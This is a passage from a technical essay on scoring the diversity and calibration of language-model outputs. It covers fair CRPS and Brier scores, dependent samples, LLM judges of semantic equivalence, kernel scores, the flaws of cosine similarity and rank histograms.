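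The correction makes less difference in some practical comparisons. In Ferro's test on seasonal rainfall forecasts from two weather centres, it lowered the scores by about 5% and did not change their order. It is also the wrong choice for some purposes. Siegert, Ferro and Stephenson (2015), in *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score*, point out that someone who must act on a ten-member forecast cares how good that forecast is, including the harm done by having only ten members. The uncorrected score is appropriate for that person, while developers who want to know whether the forecasting system is good need the corrected one.

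Siegert and colleagues show that correcting for ensemble size can change which forecast scores better. They fitted a normal curve to each ensemble and scored it with the logarithmic score. Without the correction, 29 temperatures taken from past summers scored better than ten members of a physical forecasting model. With it, the physical model scored better at every ensemble size. They also found that the uncorrected logarithmic score favours ensembles that are too wide, while the uncorrected CRPS favours ones that are too narrow, so an evaluator can't assume that small samples always reward overconfidence.

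An evaluation of a language model should usually score the distribution behind the samples, because each user gets a new draw from it. Evaluators should therefore use a fair score and check their software's settings. The scoringrules package, for example, treats the samples as the whole forecast by default.

### When one sample can be anything

Fair scores have a weakness that is easiest to see if we write the fair CRPS as an average over pairs of samples. Each pair contributes ½ (|xᵢ − y| + |xⱼ − y| − |xᵢ − xⱼ|). This is zero if the outcome lies between the two samples, however far apart they are. If both samples lie on the same side of the outcome, it is the distance from the outcome to the nearer sample.

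With samples 2, 4 and 6 and an outcome of 5, only the pair 2 and 4 fails to bracket the outcome. It contributes 1, so the average over the three pairs is 0.33. Replacing 6 with 60 doesn't change the score, because 2 and 4 each still bracket the outcome when paired with 60. With two samples, if one equals the outcome, the other can be any number and the score is still a perfect zero. Similarly, in the two-sample Brier count, if one sample matches the reference, the other can be the invalid answer X without worsening the score.

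Ferro proves that a fair score for yes-or-no outcomes has to work this way, even though it looks like a mistake. Suppose an event is very rare and the ensemble predicts it with the correct small probability. By far the most common errors are then one member predicting an event that doesn't happen, or no member predicting one that does. The forecaster can't prevent the second kind, but could eliminate the first by never predicting the event. If the score penalized a single false alarm at all, never predicting the event would be the better strategy.

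Wild samples still worsen a model's average score because two of them sometimes occur together. If both samples are 60 and the outcome is 5, the fair CRPS is 55. But if a model produces a wild sample once in 100 draws, both samples in a two-sample ensemble will be wild only once in 10,000 cases, so an evaluator may need many prompts to notice the problem.

The weakness is more serious in training, where software repeatedly makes small adjustments to a model to improve its score. *DLESyM-Ocean* (Espinosa, Cresswell-Clay and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the highest member is above the outcome, moving it closer does not improve the score. The same is true of the lowest member when it is below the outcome. Outliers can therefore drift away without raising the loss.

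Developers at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, or ECMWF, found a compromise for their AI weather model AIFS-CRPS. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, define the "almost fair" CRPS as a weighted average of the two versions:

almost fair CRPS = 0.95 × fair CRPS + 0.05 × uncorrected CRPS

In the example, replacing 6 with 60 raises the uncorrected score from 0.78 to 6.78, so the almost fair score now penalizes the outlier, rising from 0.36 to 0.66. Lang and colleagues were also concerned that the low numerical precision developers use to save computing time makes members more likely to equal the outcome exactly.

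The almost fair score has a small bias towards narrow forecasts. A coarse version of the model was trained with four members and a finer one with two. For normally distributed outcomes, the best spread under the almost fair score is about 98% of the correct spread with four members and 95% with two. Under the uncorrected score with two members, it is 38%. Espinosa and colleagues apply the same mixing value to an energy score, and Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026) still use it for their baseline in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*. An evaluator who only compares finished models has less need for this compromise and can use the fair score.

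### Samples that can see each other

The subtraction in a fair score is correct only if the samples are independent. If each sample depends on the others, the samples can be farther apart than independent ones would be, and the score will count the extra distance as variety in the underlying distribution.

Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-Size-Dependence of Deep-Learning Post-Processing Methods That Minimize an (Un)fair Score*, shows how this happens in weather forecasting. Forecasters often adjust a finished ensemble to remove systematic errors, which is called post-processing. Roberts begins with an artificial case in which the ideal adjustment is to do nothing. On each occasion, the outcome is a predictable signal s, with variance S, plus random noise with variance W. Each member is the same s plus its own random noise with variance V. If V = W, the members behave exactly like the outcome.

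The post-processing method computes the ensemble's mean, m, and replaces each member x by

b × m + c × (x − m)

The number b rescales the mean and c rescales each member's distance from it. For a perfect ensemble both should be 1. But the values that minimise the average fair CRPS are

b = MS / (MS + V)

c = [M / √((M − 1)(M − 2))] × √(R / V), where R = SV / (MS + V) + W

R is the average squared error of the adjusted mean. Roberts gives the results for S = V = W = 1, where the unadjusted ensemble has a fair CRPS of 0.564 at every size. The last column of the table is the ensemble's spread divided by the typical error of its mean, corrected for ensemble size. This ratio should be 1.

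| Members | b | c | Fair CRPS after adjustment | Spread-error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 2.37 | 0.446 | 2.45 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.23 | 0.556 | 1.24 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 1.04 | 0.564 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.564 | 1.02 |

With three members, the adjustment makes a perfect forecast look 21% better while giving it more than twice the spread it should have. Every adjusted member depends on the same mean, and a large c pushes each one away from the others. The mean distance between adjusted members is 2.68, compared with 2.24 for independent draws from the same widened distribution. Scored on such independent draws, the adjusted forecast would get about 0.66, worse than the original 0.564.

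With two members, no value of c is best, because the score keeps falling towards zero as the members get further apart and bracket the outcome more often.

The uncorrected CRPS doesn't solve the problem. With three members, it leads to a spread-error ratio of 1, but the variance of the adjusted members across occasions is only 69% of the variance of the outcomes. Neither the corrected nor the uncorrected CRPS is fair when the members depend on each other.

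Roberts finds the same effect in real forecasts. The test applies a neural network called an ensemble transformer to ECMWF predictions of weekly temperature up to six weeks ahead. The network adjusts each member after comparing it with the others. With nine members in training, the fair CRPS was slightly lower than that of a network that doesn't compare members, but the spread was about 20% larger than the error. With three members, the fair CRPS was much lower and the spread was 2.8 times the error. The formulas for the artificial case give ratios of 1.27 for nine members and 2.45 for three, so they predict the size of the effect quite well even though the network is far more complicated.

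The apparent gain also disappeared in larger ensembles. After removing average temperature differences, Roberts found that the network's adjusted nine-member forecasts seemed significantly better than the raw ones from the second week on. When the same network adjusted 100 members, its forecasts seemed worse than the raw ones, though this check covered only 24 start dates.

Roberts's remedy is a network that processes each member separately and combines information across the weeks of that member's forecast instead. Its results were nearly the same whether Roberts trained it on three or nine members, and its spread stayed close to its error. Most of its benefit came from correcting average errors. Apart from this correction, it made the first week's forecasts slightly worse. Roberts offers it only as a proof of concept, but it shows that a fair score works as intended when the members stay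 independent.

Scores that are fair for dependent members are seldom available. Ferro finds one for yes-or-no outcomes when the correlation between members is known and constant, but proves that no useful score is fair for every kind of dependence. Estimating the correlation from the ensemble being tested makes the score unfair.

### Coordinated answers and lists

The same gap lets the language model that always returns one A and one B score 0.70 on the two-sample Brier count instead of 0.30. Even a model that gives every answer the right share overall, but never repeats an answer within a pair, would score 0.60.

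No change to the formula can prevent this, because for any given target some set of samples has the highest average score. Ferro notes that a forecaster could work out that set and issue it every time instead of sampling. On the example prompt, the best pair is A and B, and the best set of four is one of each valid answer, which scores 0.50. An evaluator can use a fair score only to compare models that sample at random, and has to make sure that they do.

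Each answer needs a separate call, with chat histories and memory features off. The evaluator must also keep every sample as drawn. If someone redraws the second answer until it differs from the first, Matched's score rises from 0.30 to 0.58 although the model hasn't changed.

Several samples requested from a service at once can usually be scored fairly because ordinary systems generate them separately, but this may change. *Generalized Parallel Scaling with Interdependent Generations* (2025) describes Bridge, an addition to a language model that lets unfinished answers to the same prompt exchange information at every token. This may make the answers more useful as a group, but, like the ensemble transformer, it breaks the fair score's assumption that samples are independent.

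Lists are the most common case of dependent answers. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (2025) describes three ways to get several answers from a model. In parallel sampling, the model generates each answer independently. In enumeration, it writes several answers in one reply and can take the earlier ones into account. In the iterative method, the user repeatedly asks the model to extend a list. Only parallel sampling satisfies the independence condition.

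A model can score very differently when it gives its answers in a list. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* asked OpenAI's gpt-4o for random values, either one per call or in lists of up to 20. It measured error as the share of probability that would have to move for the model's answers to match the target. For a fair coin, the error was 0.45 with one answer per call, so about 95% of the replies named the same side. With two answers per call, the error was 0.00, as it would be if the model wrote one head and one tail each time. Across four tasks, the error was between 0.30 and 0.60 for single answers and at most 0.08 for lists of 20. The paper attributes the improvement to counting within the list, since more independent draws would reduce the noise but not change the average.

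*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) found a similar contrast when it tested 11 models on drawing numbers from standard statistical distributions. When the models wrote all the numbers in one reply, the best model passed a statistical test on 40% of the distributions and the median model on 7%. When each number came from a separate request, ten of the 11 models passed on none. Separate requests are closer to what happens when many people each ask for one answer, so an evaluator can't measure what those people get by asking for a list in one reply.

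Taking one item from each of many lists would make the items independent of each other, but it isn't a substitute, because an item's position in its list can affect what it is. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for 1,024 random digits in one reply. The digits were evenly distributed overall, but the paper reports that this way of sampling introduces biases over the course of the sequence. An evaluator who kept only the first digit of each reply could therefore get a different distribution.

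If users will ask for lists, the evaluator can treat the shares of answers in a list as a distribution the model has stated, and use the uncorrected Brier score. A list of ten with four A's, three B's, two C's and one D then scores 0.30, the maximum, and a list of A and B scores 0.20. The fair version would wrongly give these lists 0.38 and 0.70. The same reasoning applies to models trained to state several answers with a probability for each.

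This approach assumes that a good list repeats common answers, but someone asking for ten shop names rarely wants repeats. For such requests, the evaluator can treat each complete list as one answer, draw several lists in separate calls and compare them with lists written by people. This requires a way to measure the distance between lists, but it keeps the samples independent while letting the items within each list depend on each other, as they should.

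### How many samples and prompts are enough

A fair score removes the bias that comes from having few samples, but not the noise. With 1,000 prompts like the example and two samples each, Matched's average has a standard error of about 0.025. Even's average has about the same standard error, so the gap of 0.05 between the two averages has a standard error of 0.034.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of noise. Prediction noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, and averaging over more samples reduces it. Data noise comes from the particular questions in the test, and more samples per question do not reduce it. For the scores here, data noise also includes the random choice of reference answer.

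The next table shows how the standard error of the gap between Matched and Even falls as the evaluator draws more samples from each model. The last column gives the number of prompts, with one reference each, needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level.

| Samples per prompt | Standard error, 1,000 prompts, one reference | Standard error, 1,000 prompts, five references | Prompts needed |
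|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 3,700 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.013 | 1,500 |
| 8 | 0.016 | 0.008 | 760 |
| 20 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 370 |

Four samples are much better than two partly because they form six pairs instead of one. The total number of samples needed from each model varies little, from about 6,000 to 7,400. Evaluators with few prompts can therefore compensate by drawing more samples per prompt, until nearly all the remaining noise comes from the references. That noise is about 0.006 for 1,000 prompts with one reference each.

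Extra references help most when there are already many samples. With 20 samples per prompt, using five references instead of one cuts the standard error by half. With two samples, going from one reference to ten lowers the standard error from 0.034 to 0.022, but so does drawing four samples instead of two. People usually have to write the references, so it makes sense to draw more samples first.

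Paired comparison means testing both models on the same prompts and references and averaging the difference for each prompt. It doesn't reduce the variance in the example, because every prompt has the same target and Even's expected score is the same whichever reference comes up. Real prompts have different ceilings, so a model that happens to get prompts with few valid answers will score higher for that reason alone. Suppose the ceilings have a standard deviation of 0.25. Using separate sets of prompts then adds about a tenth to the variance of the difference with two samples per prompt, but more than doubles it with 20. Pairing therefore helps most once the evaluator has reduced the prediction noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* finds that in paired comparisons the prediction noise is typically still larger than the noise from the choice of prompts.

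These calculations also assume that the prompts are unrelated. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) tested this with GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems with many variants of each template. Over repeated selections of 100 problems, the share of correct answers had a standard deviation of 2.65 percentage points when every problem came from a different template. When the 100 problems came from only ten templates, it was 9.24 points, about what eight unrelated problems would give. Grouping doesn't always reduce precision this much, and the same paper found almost no loss for a set of coding tasks. But "Name a tree", "Name a flower" and "Name a bird" may well show the same collapse for the same reason. If so, an evaluator who counts them as three independent prompts will report too small an error.

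## Measuring the distance between two texts

The scores so far depend on whether two answers are equal, or how far apart they are. That is easy to determine for trees and temperatures but not for sentences. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) gives an example in which "The early Polish state" and "Poland" are the same answer to a question. The two share no words, so a measure of word overlap scores the match at 0%. The problem is worse with stories, because two samples would almost never be identical to each other or to the reference. Every model would therefore get a two-sample Brier count of about zero, including one that retells a single plot in new words each time.

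An evaluator can group answers that mean the same thing and treat each group as one answer. Alternatively, a program can turn each text into a point in space, and the evaluator can measure the distances between the points.

### Classes of equal meaning

A language model can sort the answers into classes. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) includes the prompt it uses, which gives the model a question and a numbered list of answers and asks for one class number per answer. In the prompt's example, two answers that name Paris as the capital of France share a class, even though one begins with "I guess", and an answer that names Berlin is in a separate class. Other evaluators train a smaller classifier instead, as Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) did for open-ended prompts in *NoveltyBench*.

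The evaluator then applies the two-sample Brier count to the classes instead of to exact answers. The score is strictly proper for the distribution over classes, but it does not measure any variation within a class.

The score therefore depends on how broad the classes are. If every story is a class of its own, every model scores about 0. If all stories count as one class, both samples always match the reference and each other, so every model scores 1. The judge's instructions have to specify which differences put two stories in different classes.

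The answers need to be sorted into classes, not just compared in pairs. Suppose a judge calls story 2 the same as story 1 because they share a plot, and the same as story 3 because they share characters, but calls stories 1 and 3 different. If the reference is always story 2, a perfect model scores 2 − 1 = 1. If a model instead gives stories 1 and 3 half the time each, both of its samples always match the reference, but they match each other only half the time. It scores 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, which beats the perfect model, so the score is no longer proper.

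### When the judge makes mistakes

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two errors a judge can make when sorting answers by meaning. The judge can split answers that mean the same thing, which makes a model look more varied than it is, or merge answers that differ, which makes it look less varied.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how such errors distort a measured rate. They consider verdicts of correct or incorrect, but the algebra is the same for "same" and "different". Let q₁ be the chance that the judge recognises two equal answers as equal, and q₀ the chance that it recognises two different answers as different. If the true share of equal pairs is θ, the judge will report on average

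(q₀ + q₁ − 1) × θ + (1 − q₀)

Both parts of the Brier score are shares of equal pairs, so the whole score changes in the same way. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, the values Lee and colleagues use as an illustration, Matched falls to the judge as follows:

| | True Brier score | Score with the faulty judge |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Even | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Careless | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Collapsed | −0.20 | 0.18 |

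The scores stay in the same order, and the target still has the best score. The gaps between scores shrink to 60% of their true size, so the evaluator needs more prompts to detect them. If people label a sample of pairs, the evaluator can estimate q₀ and q₁ and reverse the formula to recover the true scores.

This result assumes that the error rates are the same for all pairs, which is optimistic. If the judge always merges C and D, a model that gives C 30% of the time and never gives D ties with Matched. A model's samples also tend to share more phrasing with each other than with a human-written reference. A judge that recognises every repeat among the samples but only half of the true matches with the reference has the same effect as deducting two points for a repeat. This rewards a model for giving the invalid answer a tenth of the time. Evaluators should therefore check the judge separately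 on sample-sample pairs and sample-reference pairs.

Judges agree with people best on short factual answers. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* cites audits that found about 94% accuracy on such answers, and most of the errors were long-winded refusals that the judge split. In *SciEGQA* (2025), a test on scientific documents, the majority vote of several judges agreed with people on 184 of 200 answers. *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) sets a harder task, in which judges and two experts grade how far five answers agree in meaning. On 100 such lists, the judges matched the experts' grade exactly 66% of the time and came within one point 91% of the time. Zhang and colleagues' classifier was right on 79 of 100 pairs of open-ended answers. These studies measure different things, but the answers for which variety matters most seem to be the hardest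 to sort.

### Embeddings and kernel scores

An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that a trained model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers, and an evaluator can use the distances between these points directly in the energy score. The evaluator then doesn't have to draw boundaries between classes of answers, and an answer that is close to correct gets partial credit.

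The general version is the kernel score, which can also be written with a similarity k(x, y), called a kernel, in place of a distance. In work first published in 2023, Gruber and Buettner (2024), in *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models*, define it as

S(P, y) = E k(X, X′) − 2 E k(X, y)

where X and X′ are independent samples from the model and lower is better. If k is 1 for equal answers and 0 for different ones, this is the Brier score with its sign reversed. A common choice for embeddings is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant γ sets how quickly it falls.

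The kernel score is closely related to the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which statisticians use to test whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. If Y and Y′ are independent draws from the target, then

MMD² = E k(X, X′) − 2 E k(X, Y) + E k(Y, Y′)

The first two terms are the average kernel score. The third is the similarity between two references for the same prompt, and it doesn't depend on the model. A single reference per prompt is therefore enough to rank models by the kernel score, but not to compute the MMD. With the equal-or-different kernel, the squared MMD is the squared error from the Brier case, such as Even's 0.05, which also took a second reference to estimate. Gruber (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores*, notes that the MMD is for this reason not strictly a proper score, although it has the same optimum as the kernel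 score.

Some evaluators compare whole collections of generated and human texts. Pooling the answers to many prompts in this way would supply enough references for an MMD, but it can miss collapse. For example, a model might always give the same answer to a given prompt, with the answers to 10,000 prompts each drawn once from that prompt's target. Its pooled answers would look just like a collection of human ones. The kernel score detects the collapse because it compares samples within each prompt.

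### Bias, variance and covariance

Gruber and Buettner also split the average kernel score into parts. Training the same kind of model again, on different data or from a different random start, produces a different distribution P̂. If ‖P‖² stands for the average similarity of two independent draws from P, and ‖P − Q‖² for the squared MMD, then

average score = −‖Q‖² + ‖E[P̂] − Q‖² + E‖P̂ − E[P̂]‖²

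The first term is noise, which no model can remove. The second is bias, the distance from the target to the average of the training runs. The third is variance, which measures how much the runs differ from one another.

Collapse can appear in either the bias or the variance. If every run produces Collapsed, the bias is 0.50 and the variance is 0. If half the runs always answer A and the other half always answer B, the average distribution is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0), so the bias is only 0.10 but the variance is 0.50. Pooling answers from several runs would help only in the second case.

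Covariance shows how much pooling can help. For a pool of n models, the variance term becomes

(1/n) × variance + (1 − 1/n) × covariance

where the covariance measures how far the models share the same deviations. For an image generator saved at successive stages of training, Gruber and Buettner estimated a variance of 0.0052 and a covariance of 0.0049. Pooling any number of these versions would therefore improve the score by at most 0.0003.

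They also produced collapse on purpose by training 20 image generators on handwritten digits after reducing the zeros to about 1% of the images. After a few rounds of training, the models stopped producing proper zeros. The bias rose while the variance kept falling, so the runs were failing in the same way. When they reduced the twos or the threes instead, the bias was higher than usual but the models did not collapse.

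Their language experiments applied the same mathematics to a different problem, measuring a model's uncertainty. They used open OPT models with up to 13 billion parameters, sampling 20 answers to each of 7,983 questions from the CoQA dataset and ten to each of 17,943 from TriviaQA. They embedded the answers and measured uncertainty as the negative of the average similarity between them. This "kernel entropy" predicted which answers were wrong better than earlier measures in almost all cases.

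A version that compares strings without an embedding also did well. Gruber and Buettner report the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty than a right one, where guessing would score 0.5. For the largest model on CoQA, this version scored 0.700, compared with 0.641 for an older measure of word overlap. For the smallest model on TriviaQA, the older measure did better, scoring 0.582 compared with 0.520 for the string version.

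These questions have one right answer, so variety was a sign of error. On an open-ended prompt, the same low entropy might be a sign of collapse. The experiments show that embeddings carry useful information about agreement between answers, but they don't test whether a kernel score can identify the right amount of variety. The choice of embedding mattered much more than the choice of kernel, and cosine similarity worked about as well as the Gaussian kernel. These results hold for measuring uncertainty, but it would be a mistake to rely on them when designing a score.

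### The trap in cosine similarity

Waghmare and Ziegel's condition on the distance h in a kernel score can also be stated without placing the texts in a space. Each text in a list is given a positive or negative weight, and the weights add up to zero. Each pair's distance is then multiplied by both texts' weights, and the sum of these products must never be positive, whatever the texts and weights. *Generalized Engression Models* (2026) shows that when the weights are the differences P − Q, a model's average loss minus the target's equals minus one half of this sum. If the sum could be positive, some model would therefore beat the target, as happened with the three stories. For the score to be strictly proper, the sum must be zero only when all the weights are zero.

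Straight-line distance between embeddings meets both conditions for distributions of embeddings. The angle between two embeddings meets only the first, although *Generalization of the energy distance by Bernstein functions* (2021) notes that raising such a distance to a power below one makes it meet the second too.

The usual way to compare embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. Recent studies of collapse use it as a measure of variety, among them *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). An obvious choice of distance is then one minus the cosine. But if the evaluator scales the embeddings to length 1, as is common, then for two such embeddings u and v

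‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v), so 1 − cos(u, v) = ½‖u − v‖²

This is the squared distance, the one case in which the energy score is not strictly proper. If m_P and m_Q are the average embeddings of the model's answers and the target's, the model's average loss exceeds the target's by exactly ½‖m_P − m_Q‖², which depends only on those two averages.

Suppose a prompt has four equally good answers, called north, east, south and west. Their embeddings are spaced evenly around a bland fifth answer in the middle, each at an angle of 30 degrees from it. People never give the middle answer. The table shows average scores, and lower is better.

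| Model's answers | One minus cosine | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| All four equally often (the target) | 0.125 | 0.302 |
| Only north and south | 0.125 | 0.354 |
| Always the middle answer | 0.134 | 0.518 |
| Always north | 0.250 | 0.604 |

With one minus the cosine, a model that never gives two of the four answers scores the same as the target, because its average embedding is the same. A model that always gives the bland answer scores almost as well, even though an evaluator would want to catch a model that has collapsed to a single safe reply resembling everything people say. Straight-line distance separates all four models clearly, and anyone who has the cosine can compute it as √(2 − 2 cos).

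According to the review *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023), statisticians have shown that in spaces with very many dimensions, straight-line distance detects only differences in the average and in the total spread. All the distances in such spaces tend to be nearly the same, and over a narrow range a distance and its square rank models almost identically. Embeddings of answers to one prompt probably vary in far fewer directions than they have dimensions, so straight-line distance may miss less in practice. An evaluator can check by removing some kinds of answers from a set of human answers and seeing whether the score gets worse.

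### What an embedding leaves out

No distance between embeddings can recover information that the embeddings omit. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) proves that a proper score stays proper when applied to transformed outcomes, and that a strictly proper score stays strictly proper if the transformation gives different outcomes different values. If an embedding mapped the invalid answer X to the same point as A, a model with probabilities (0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2) would tie with Matched despite being wrong a fifth of the time.

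Embeddings blur such distinctions, especially negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about grants that differ by two words and have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raises the similarity to 0.98. *Eigenvalue Calibration for Semantic Embeddings of Large Language Models* (Gruber, Walha and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in which Phi-4 Mini answered a question about Bollywood, Hollywood and Lollywood 20 times. Eight answers correctly named the film industry and 12 wrongly mentioned film-making in the Indian subcontinent. The embeddings were so close that a measure of concentration, which equals 1 for complete agreement, came to 0.81. It would have been 0.6 if the two groups had been unrelated.

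Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough test in *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*. They damaged 500 human passages in nine ways, for example by inserting contradictions, reversing causes and effects or shuffling sentences. As a control, they paraphrased the passages without changing their meaning. They then measured the MMD between each altered set and other human texts, in units of the normal variation between human sets.

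With MiniLM, a popular small embedding, contradictions and reversed causes moved the MMD by 0.0 units. Liu and colleagues' method takes its embeddings from inside a large language model, Qwen3.5-27B, after a prompt about the passage's coherence. Its score moved by 84 units for contradictions and 26 for reversed causes, but only 6 for harmless paraphrases. Crossing four embeddings with four ways of comparing distributions showed that the choice of embedding affected the results more than the choice of comparison. GPT-2's features with a Gaussian-kernel MMD detected three of the nine kinds of damage, while the Qwen features detected all nine even with a different comparison.

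MiniLM, which takes little compute, was still useful for ranking. Across eight versions of GPT-2, its ranking had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.93 with people's rankings of how interesting, sensible and human-like the texts were. GPT-2 is weak by current standards, and its versions differed a lot in quality. Stronger models are more likely to differ in ways that MiniLM cannot detect.

Embeddings can also exaggerate differences that don't matter, which lets a collapsed model improve its score without adding any new ideas. Suppose a model always gives the same answer and every reference is at a distance of 1 from it, so its energy score is 1. If it instead writes that answer in two contrasting styles, half the time each, the embedding moves 0.58 to one side or the other, in a direction in which the references don't vary. The distance to the references rises to 1.15, but half the average distance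 between samples rises from 0 to 0.29, so the score improves to 0.87. The model still can't beat the target, because the score is proper, but it could score better than a model with more real variety.

### Combining several measures

People's judgments of variety don't always match distances between embeddings. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) asked three people to rate each set of five stories and compared the results for three training methods. A measure trained to recognise diversity in stories matched the people's ranking better than cosine distance did. The leading method beat one rival by 31% in people's ratings but by only 10.5% on the automatic measure, possibly because people gave less credit for variety when the stories were bad.

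One way to address these problems is to average scores from several embeddings and judges. *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models* (2026) proves that a weighted average of a strictly proper score and a proper one is strictly proper. By the same argument, an average of merely proper scores is proper, and a model ties with the target on the average only if it ties on every score. The model therefore scores worse than the target if at least one score can detect a difference between them.

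Whether an evaluator detects a lack of variety can depend on the choice of measures. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. An embedding trained on meaning gave average distances of 0.825 for people and 0.824 for the models, while one trained on style gave 0.348 for people and 0.089 for the models. An evaluator who used only the meaning embedding would have concluded that the models were as varied as people.

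The choice of distance measure won't change some comparisons much. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) scored the novelty of 60 sets of outputs with a language-model judge and with an embedding, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. Agreement was weaker for single outputs. Even when two measures give similar results, both can differ from human judgments.

The weights are a matter of judgment. They don't affect the optimum, but they can change how imperfect models rank, so the evaluator should set them before seeing any results. One of the measures can be as simple as the answer's length or whether the answer is valid. A Brier score on validity alone would give a 0.08-point penalty to the model that replaced half its A's with X, enough to break its tie with Matched.

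## Rank histograms for generated answers

A proper score can show that a model falls short of the target, but not whether its answers are too alike, too varied or simply too long. Weather forecasters investigate such faults with a chart called a rank histogram. Three groups of researchers proposed it independently in 1996 and 1997, according to Heinrich (2020), in *On the number of bins in a rank histogram*. For generated answers, an evaluator could make one as follows:

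1. Draw M answers to a prompt from the model, each in a separate call.
2. Add the reference answer, which makes M + 1 answers.
3. Sort them from lowest to highest by some number, such as length.
4. Record the position of the reference, which is its rank.
5. Repeat this for many prompts and draw a bar chart of how often each rank occurred.

If the model's answers follow the target distribution, the reference and the M samples are all draws from the same distribution, and statisticians call such draws exchangeable. The reference is then equally likely to take any of the M + 1 positions in the ranking, each with probability 1/(M + 1), so the chart has M + 1 bars of about equal height. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *DriveOddsBench* for a test of models that generate driving videos. The proof works for any target distribution, so an evaluator can pool prompts with different, unknown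 targets and needs only one reference per prompt.

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 prompts for short stories, draws nine samples from a model for each, and ranks the human reference among them by length. If the model is calibrated, each of the histogram's ten bars holds about 100 references, give or take about ten by chance. If the model always writes a story of the median human length for the prompt, about half the references are shorter than all nine samples and half are longer, so the two end bars hold about 500 each and the other bars are empty.

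A U-shaped histogram usually means the samples are too alike. A hump in the middle means they are too varied, so the reference rarely falls near either end. A slope means the samples tend to be too high or too low on the measured quantity. For example, if the reference is usually among the longest answers, the model's answers are too short.

A forecaster who states a full distribution F doesn't need samples. The probability integral transform replaces the rank with F(y), the forecast probability of an outcome no higher than the observed outcome y. For a continuous outcome and a correct forecast, F(y) is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The rank among M samples is a rough version of F(y).

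### Ties and the test for flatness

Ties are common when a model repeats itself, and the evaluator has to break them at random. For the example prompt, suppose B is one word long, A is two, C is three, D is four, and the invalid answer X is five. The table shows the average number of references in each bar for 1,000 such prompts, again with nine samples each.

| Bar | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
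|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Collapsed | 340 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 340 |
| Even | 122 | 129 | 137 | 137 | 126 | 106 | 85 | 65 | 51 | 42 |
| Careless | 155 | 164 | 167 | 153 | 126 | 96 | 69 | 43 | 21 | 6 |

Collapsed always answers A. The reference is also A on 400 prompts, and random tie-breaking spreads these references evenly over the ten bars. The reference is B on 300 prompts, where it is shorter than every sample, and C or D on the other 300, where it is longer. If the evaluator placed the reference below every sample it tied with instead of breaking ties at random, Matched would have about 316 references in its first bar and would wrongly look biased.

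The usual test for flatness is the chi-square test. For each bar, the evaluator squares the difference between the observed and expected counts and divides by the expected count, then adds up the results. With ten bars, the total averages 9 for a calibrated model and exceeds 16.9 only 5% of the time. In the table, the totals are 120 for Even, 344 for Careless and 1,440 for Collapsed. About 130 prompts give an 80% chance of detecting Even's error, whereas separating Even from Matched with the Brier score took 760 prompts with eight samples each. However, the Brier comparison also included noise from a second model, and the histogram's advantage depends on sorting by a number that happens to expose the error.

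Judging flatness by eye is unreliable when there are few prompts. Heinrich used the judgments of more than 15 statisticians on 432 charts to estimate how uneven a chart must look before people reject it. With 100 observations and more than nine bars, they would reject a perfectly calibrated forecast over a third of the time. Heinrich therefore recommends merging bars for viewing but running the flatness test on the original ranks, because merging loses information.

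Checking only the average rank isn't enough to show that a histogram is flat. *Generative Modeling* (2025) describes a model that estimated the parameters of 2,000 simulated Ebola outbreaks. The true value's average rank was close to the middle for every parameter, but the chi-square test clearly rejected flatness for three of them. Real forecasts often fail flatness tests. In *Distributional Regression U-Nets for the Postprocessing of Precipitation Ensemble Forecasts* (2024), the raw rainfall ensemble passed one at only 6% of locations.

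### Reducing an answer to one number

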